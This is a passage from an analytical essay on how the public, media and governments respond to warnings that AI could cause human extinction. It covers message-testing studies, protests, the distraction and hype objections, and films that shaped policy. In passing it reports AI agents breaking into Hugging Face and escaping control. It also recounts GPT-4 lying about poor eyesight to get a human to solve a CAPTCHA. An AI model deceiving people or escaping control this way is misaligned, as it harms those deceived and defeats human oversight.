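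There was no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the arguments. Audience members may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the change.

The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, its median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in Katja Grace's 2023 survey, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares's talk might change sceptical students' views more, because they have further to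 move, or less, because they would be looking for flaws.

### Whether the change lasts

Kestin and Soares didn't survey their audience again, so nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted until the following week. Research on other subjects suggests that many such changes fade. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with a campaign for governor of Texas to assign television advertising at random across the state's media markets. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but only briefly.

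Jessica Nolan's study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, is a closer comparison because it examined whether the film's effects lasted and whether viewers acted. People who had just seen the film knew more about global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions. A month later, Nolan found that this willingness did not necessarily turn into action.

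The ten-point fall in YouGov's series after the argument over the pause letter is also consistent with fading. But different people answered each poll, so the series can't show whether those who were frightened in 2023 calmed down. Unlike with an election advertisement, the public keeps hearing about AI. A small effect that fades in a week could still keep concern high if people see a new headline every few days.

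### What people say would make them act

People who worry about AI might sign a petition, call a politician's office or do nothing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages people thought were most likely to make them act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

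The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. If a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as most compelling 1,400 times and as least compelling 700 times, its score is (1,400 − 700) / 3,500, or 0.2. A score of zero means people picked it as most and least compelling equally often. With this method, people can't call every message compelling, as they can when they rate one message at a time.

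Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are relative, because each time one message wins, another loses. Even if all 18 messages had made people want to phone their representative, one theme would still have come last. The test shows that most people say another theme would move them more than extinction, which matters when a campaigner has room for only one message, but it doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to move people.

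Three wordings are also too few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages was a short story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, and without it the mental health messages had an average effect of zero. A single weak message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, but they acknowledge that they tested only a small part of what a campaigner might try.

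The respondents also only said what would make them act, and were not asked to do anything, such as sign a petition. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people care a great deal about jobs but rarely connect the threat to their own job with politics, because they think it is up to them to retrain. The theme with the highest score may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

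Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. They believe that the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But Seismic had already found in a survey of five countries in June 2025 that jobs and relationships were promising themes, and the October test supported focusing on them. Seismic plans to win public support by talking about everyday harms, then use that support to get rules that also guard against catastrophe. For example, anger over the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

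### Why talk of extinction may not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing views. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might attract people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the message.

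This explanation doesn't fit the test very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The theme of children came second, and focus groups discussing it repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves. If thoughts of death made people turn away, those themes should have done poorly too. The Harvard audience also raised its estimates after an hour of talk about everyone dying, though its members had chosen to attend.

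The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times and is 512 times as great. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first four months will expect it to be only 10 times as great, so a scenario like *AI 2027* will seem absurdly fast to them. This could explain why people don't believe in a sudden takeover, but it doesn't explain why those who already say extinction is likely do so little about it.

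The third reason is that people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people have had a job or been a teenager, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Films depict one, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes make the danger seem fictional. This reason fits the ranking best because jobs and children are the two themes closest to everyday life.

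All three are borrowed from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them affects how people respond to warnings about AI. A simpler possible explanation is that people find a message about jobs more compelling because they think job losses are more likely than extinction, and most AI researchers would agree. In that case, their response is a judgment about the evidence, and no psychological barrier is needed to explain it.

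### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the people of a nearby town slowly die of radiation. The size of its audience shows that many people are willing to watch a story about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that drew public attention to an issue and moved people to act.

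They explain the film's success by personal experience. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of AI. This explanation is plausible for Europe and Japan, but most of the film's American viewers had never lived through an air raid. The film may have created the personal connection itself by setting the war among farmers, students and hospital staff in Kansas. If so, a film about AI could do the same without historical precedent.

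It is less certain that the film changed many minds. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions, a result they called "unexpected" in the title of their 1986 paper. Most viewers already knew that a nuclear war would be horrible, so they learned little from the film. An immediate survey would also miss any effect that developed over months of discussion.

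The film can't have created the mass movement against nuclear weapons, which had already begun. In June 1982, more than a year before the broadcast, about a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear arsenals. The film may have helped that campaign, since viewers it upset could join local groups and support a simple demand.

### What people have done about AI

Before 2026, expert warnings had led to little visible public action. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but remained rare. Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported Adam Raine's suicide and searches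 for "AI suicide" rose sharply.

The contrast is striking, but "AI extinction" is an odd phrase to search for. Someone who had just heard a warning from Geoffrey Hinton would be more likely to search for his name. Searches also show curiosity rather than commitment, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that donations and membership of campaign groups would be better measures.

A protest in San Francisco on 17 September 2026 was small, at a time when warnings of catastrophe might have been expected to draw crowds. The heads of the AI companies were themselves giving such warnings that month, and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Protesters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and City Hall, calling for a pause and an international treaty. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026),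 they wrote "Extinction is on the table" in chalk on the pavement. Africanews counted dozens of protesters, while Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the number at about two dozen. Around 43,000 people were in the city for Dreamforce, the technology conference next door to Anthropic's offices.

London's protests have been larger. More than 300 people marched there in February 2026, and hundreds joined another march, organised by the campaign group Pause AI UK, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The protesters quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* said they came because of extinction or loss of control. So messages about extinction do move some people to act, including some who say the danger sounds like science fiction. But the few hundred marchers are far fewer than the millions who tell pollsters that AI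 will probably destroy humanity.

AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres a central part of their campaigns.

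Communities also voted directly on data centres, and most of the measures to restrict them passed. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio alone. The measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

These votes support Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people act on what is close to home. In CBS News' polling earlier in the year, people who didn't want a data centre nearby worried about its effects on the environment and local resources. The lack of action on extinction may also partly reflect a lack of opportunity, because residents can vote against a data centre but have no ballot measure on superintelligence to support.

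Data centres were still not the most important issue for voters, according to CBS News. It is also unclear how much fear of AI itself contributed to the vote against them. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more opposed to having a data centre in their community, but that view could come from worries about jobs, children or electricity bills as easily as from a fear of extinction.

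## The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and promotes AI companies

Many critics of extinction warnings want governments to deal with the harm AI already does, much as Americans who voted against data centres in November 2026 acted on an immediate concern. They object that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. They also object that it helps AI companies, by making their products sound powerful and by inviting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. These objections are about the effects of the warnings and don't show that the danger is unreal.

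### Limited attention

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by asking people to focus on today's problems instead of science fiction.

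*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, lists harms they think get neglected, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes two arrests by Detroit police. Officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. Police also held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a car theft, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) a "ruse" that leaves people too distracted to notice such harms.

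They argue that attention is limited, that extinction takes up a good deal of it, that this attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, and that present harms deserve it more. Space on a front page and time on a committee's calendar are plainly limited. It is less obvious that a person's capacity for worry is limited in the same way, because someone can worry about two things at once. An article about extinction may also displace one about a new phone rather than one about a wrongful arrest. Whether present harms deserve more attention depends on how likely extinction is, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone will think extinction deserves more.

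In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, Bender and Hanna add that people who cared about humanity's future would work to cut carbon emissions, not build ever-larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of company heads who warn about AI while building it, but it doesn't apply to campaigners who want them to stop.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi used headline experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the sets of five headlines would differ in content but not in style.

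They recruited participants through the online panel Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

In February they asked what AI would cause or be capable of causing. They realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

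| What people rated | Month and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
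| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. If the headlines had affected nothing, about three of the 69 would have had a P below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and the adjusted P corrects for this.

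Only one of the seven results on present harms points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the significance threshold, but that alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result. The June repeat gives a better reason for doubt, because the rating rose slightly. Based on the published P value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely among Americans. The June experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect confined to them.

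One result clearly counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In February, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too, which suggests that alarm about one danger from AI can spread to another. The evidence for this effect was weaker in June.

In June, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. These impact ratings may be a poor guide to what people think is at stake, because it is hard to believe that they think an existential catastrophe would matter about as much as biased software or lost jobs.

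Another weakness of the ratings as a test of limited attention is that a participant could give every danger a high score, whereas an editor who puts one story on the front page must move another. Ranking the dangers would be a closer test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, and for support for a petition, in the earlier experiments, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about present harms immediately afterwards. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones. Hoes is right to qualify the claim, because the experiments didn't test effects on the decisions of editors, funders and legislators.

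### Newsrooms, research and legislatures

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of an obsession with doomsday that hides a deadlier problem: American regulators no longer function. He wrote days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the subject was widely covered in the news.

Over a longer period, extinction took up much less of the coverage. Allaham and colleagues found that 7.2% of articles reporting harms from AI between 2022 and October 2024 mentioned existential risk, while about half mentioned societal harms such as lost jobs. Even if each article that mentioned existential risk had displaced one about present harms, coverage of present harms would have been only about 8% larger without them. This estimate doesn't account for prominence, and one front-page story may matter more than twenty inside the paper. The data also end too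 early to test Bode's complaint about September 2026.

Money might influence what newsrooms cover. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column hostile to Anthropic, points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of the company, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The centre offers news organisations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at *The Guardian* and elsewhere. Readers have good reason to want to know about this funding, but it isn't evidence of what the reporters write about, and it may pay for extra reporters rather than move existing ones away from other subjects.

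The closest thing to evidence that talk of extinction crowds out research on present harms is a complaint by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel says that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions rather than the technologies that are hurting people now. If he is right, some crowding out happens in universities, but the cause is a taste for novelty. His complaint would apply to a scholar who studies bias in an experimental chatbot that hardly anyone uses as much as to one who studies extinction. To show that extinction research in particular is to blame, someone would have to track grants over time and find that its funding grew at the expense of research on present harms.

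Bender and Hanna begin their book with the eighth of Chuck Schumer's US Senate forums on AI, held in late 2023. Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom), and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. This supports the book's claim that the subject fascinates powerful people. But other forums in the series of nine dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, so extinction did not push present harms off Schumer's agenda.

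*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by a member of staff at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, says that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

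That order of events fits his account, but it fits ordinary lobbying about costs equally well. The contrast with earlier years is also less sharp than he suggests. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines could cause human extinction, and concluded that this fear should have little effect on current policy. Officials therefore already knew about the idea, and in 2023 they began to take it more seriously.

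A bill that Anthropic supports shows how a focus on catastrophe could leave out smaller harms. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the draft would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, so Zeteo is unfair to describe it as permission to kill up to 50 people. Still, the bill wouldn't help Robert Williams, who would need a separate law. The distraction objection is right about legislatures only if work on bills like this one makes that separate law less likely to pass.

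### How unlikely a disaster has to be before people can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), which he wrote with Matthew Connelly, and in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which he wrote alone. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of an emergency room, which treats many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart patients because sending a real heart patient home would be much worse.

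Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about one in 100.

Price suggests comparing the danger from AI with that of commercial flying. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The median AI researcher in Katja Grace's 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, which is 500,000 times as high. The comparison is awkward because it compares a single flight with a whole technology, but a better one would hardly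 close a gap of that size.

Price concludes that those who want to set the danger aside have the heavier burden of proof. They need to be almost certain they are right, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain.

Price considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who manage risks often have to use experts' rough estimates. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand action by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

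Bender and Hanna would not accept that reply, because they think p(doom) estimates come from fantasy rather than data. The researchers' inconsistent answers give this view some support. But even strong doubt about the estimates leaves the risk far above Price's limit. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that the experts' figures are worthless and that the real risk is zero. The remaining 5% chance that the experts' 5% estimate is right still leaves a risk of 0.25%, which is 25,000 times the limit. To get below it, the sceptic would need to be more than 99.999% sure.

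Price's argument shows that the danger deserves some attention, but not how much. It also doesn't refute the distraction objection, because a serious risk can still draw attention away from other serious problems. He replies that governments will have to regulate both kinds of risk anyway, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also want people to discuss both. Addressing both together works well for measures that serve both purposes, such as independent testing before release, but less well when money for one has to come out of the budget for the other.

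### Danger as advertising

A company that says its product might destroy the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", which he defines as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The term also covers warnings about dangers other than extinction. For example, a critic who warns that a hiring program can read applicants' characters from their faces is accepting its maker's claims about what it can do.

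Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that companies volunteer alarming stories about their models because such stories make excellent free advertising. Its example comes from the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which describes the model's testing and failures. In the card's best-known story, GPT-4 claims to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out robots. The card leaves out the experimenters' prompts and interventions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others repeated the story, which made the model seem more independent than it was. Leaving out the prompts and interventions was a fault, but it doesn't show why OpenAI did so.

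Critics also doubt that company heads believe their own warnings. According to *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), industry leaders who thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have shut down their data centres at once. But most of the warnings are about later systems, and leaders usually answer that if careful people don't build AI, careless people will. That answer is hard to disprove and convenient for the leaders, because it would justify building almost anything.

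Alexander (2026) replies to such suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, arguing that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in the warnings. He cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Brauner and Chan also note that more than 100 professors of AI signed the 2023 statement.

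Alexander overstates his case a little when he says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had ties to a major AI company, because Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years. Hanna and Bender would add that many academic groups take industry money. But Hinton left Google before campaigning, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Both choices would be odd if the aim was to promote AI companies. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people with a financial interest in AI can hold either opinion.

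Alexander also points to Dario Amodei, who was discussing with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013 whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies could cooperate on safety. He also hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

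This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Anthropic's products. But Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, accepts that people like Coxon are sincere. A warning can advertise a product whether or not the speaker believes it, so the charge depends on how warnings affect sales and investment.

Investors pushed Anthropic's shares 17% above the offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The newspaper calls this perverse but also sensible, since investors profit if the fears are wrong and money will no longer matter if they are right. The warnings did not scare investors away, but the sale doesn't show that they attracted any, since investors could also see Anthropic's products and growth. The example of LeCun's company suggests that AI companies can raise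 money without such warnings.

Warnings can also hurt AI companies. In Politico's poll that September, 26% of Americans thought the warnings were marketing, and nearly half wanted a pause in AI development, which no company selling AI would want its marketing to achieve. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that AI companies now sound suspicious whatever they say. If they warn that future AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted remarks in which Amodei wrote of needing to win back trust and said the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

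The pauses in training in 2026 are harder to explain as advertising than the warnings are. A company spends little to issue a warning, but if it stops training, it keeps paying for its staff and computers while its rivals catch up. A pause after a security failure may still serve the company's interests, because another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could harm it more than the pause. The pause is therefore evidence that the company takes some danger seriously, though not necessarily extinction.

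Some critics of the industry think accusations of hype miss the point. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call them "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. They mention people whose visas the authorities revoked because AI tools flagged something those people had said. The revocations harmed them whether or not the tools were as capable as their makers claimed.

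### Rules that favour large companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states, which he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

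In May 2025 Sacks said that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of him, also quotes his attack in August 2026 on a proposed body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that it would slow American companies down, let China win and end in regulatory capture.

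The economic reasoning is sound if companies of every size have to take the same safety tests. If a test costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half its money. But a rule that applied only to the most expensive models would fall mainly on companies like Anthropic and exempt the start-up.

Sacks's charge also seems to conflict with the one from the left. *Nature*'s editorial said that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", and Kayser-Bril says much the same. Sacks thinks the same idea produces too much regulation. Both charges could be true, since a company could want weak rules on bias and strict rules on powerful models. But if strict rules and weak rules both count as proof that companies use the idea for their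 own benefit, no government decision could disprove the claim.

Anthropic's critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally gain from lighter rules. His attack is also evidence that warnings can hurt the company that issues them, since a company that hopes to influence the government would rather not have the White House as an enemy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks's post as the latest sign of months of growing frustration. None of this settles whether a testing body would be a good idea, because a rule can protect the public even if the company that asked for it also benefits.

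### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest alternative to the extinction warnings in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they think that people can keep control of it and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They still consider it important, and count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

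They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. A new model may appear in months, but hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their work to suit them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a machine would gain great power while pursuing a flawed goal. They think companies will give an AI system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that took a request for paperclips too literally would fail long before anyone let it run a factory. They expect the serious problems to come from accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power.

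They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failures and attacks. They oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies. If they are right, fear of extinction can not only distract from other harms but also lead governments to adopt measures that make those harms worse.

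In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies, including in professions that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to be cautious. They add that an AI company can use its systems for its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them, and so might build far more capable AI before most of the economy has changed.

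The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence for each side. The agents' escape counts against the view that ordinary precautions will keep AI under control, but people stopped the attack within days by ordinary means.

Newer evidence bears on whether AI can speed up its own development. According to The Business Times, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as they had a year earlier. More computing power did not explain the change, and the newspaper attributes it to AI getting better at helping Anthropic improve its models. This supports Alexander and his colleagues' argument about research inside a company, though it is little help in predicting how fast hospitals and courts will change.

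The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, members of both accepted that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that AI this capable would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that aligning AI with human goals was an unsolved problem, and that companies should be more open and accept audits. They disagree mainly about how soon such AI might arrive, but a government could require audits without settling that question.

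## How the stories enter government and law

A government can require AI companies to accept audits without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. Most of the measures that politicians have defended by warning of catastrophe consist of ordinary tests, reports and inspections. To judge whether a story influenced one of these measures, it helps to know what a politician saw or heard, when, and how much of it appears in the measure's text.

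### Films and presidents

On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch real missiles.

*Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, describes what followed. At a White House meeting about nuclear arms the next Wednesday, Reagan retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. After months of studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications, in September 1984.

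Few cases of a film affecting technology policy are better documented, because Kaplan identifies the meeting, the question, the answer and the document. The film helps explain when the White House took up the subject more than what the directive said. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967, so through the film Reagan heard a warning that an expert had given sixteen years earlier. Officials also had other reasons to act. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and elsewhere.

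The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting computers from intruders like the teenager, but it did not address the other half of the plot, in which a machine might start a war by mistake.

Reagan saw *The Day After* that October, before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. That was already his position, although people often credit the film with turning him towards arms control.

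The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. In October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine at the start. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

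As Biden's aide Reed described it, the film at most added to a worry that Biden already had. The film can't have prompted work on the order, because the White House announced on 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, that it was developing one. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard how software could clone a voice, and the order has a section on labelling material made by AI. The only evidence for the film's influence is one anecdote, which Reed told while publicising the order.

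### Terminators at the Pentagon

Critics nicknamed Reagan's planned missile defence system "Star Wars" in 1983, and military officials have referred to films when discussing AI ever since. Reynolds (2023) collects examples in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people do, even if the decisions are bad.

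Selva worried about handing such decisions to machines, while Work worried about falling behind. An official with *The Terminator* in mind may favour either restraint or an arms race. Reynolds fears that talk of the Terminator mostly encourages an arms race, because no side wants to be without killer robots. Such talk also draws attention away from the duller software that armies already use to sort data and suggest targets. The technology company Palantir, for instance, has claimed that its software informs targeting decisions in Ukraine.

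Science fiction can also be an obstacle for officers who want more AI. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe AI was "real and not just science fiction".

These quotations show how officials explain AI, but not where they got their views. In 2012, four years before Selva mentioned the Terminator, the Pentagon issued a directive that required human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

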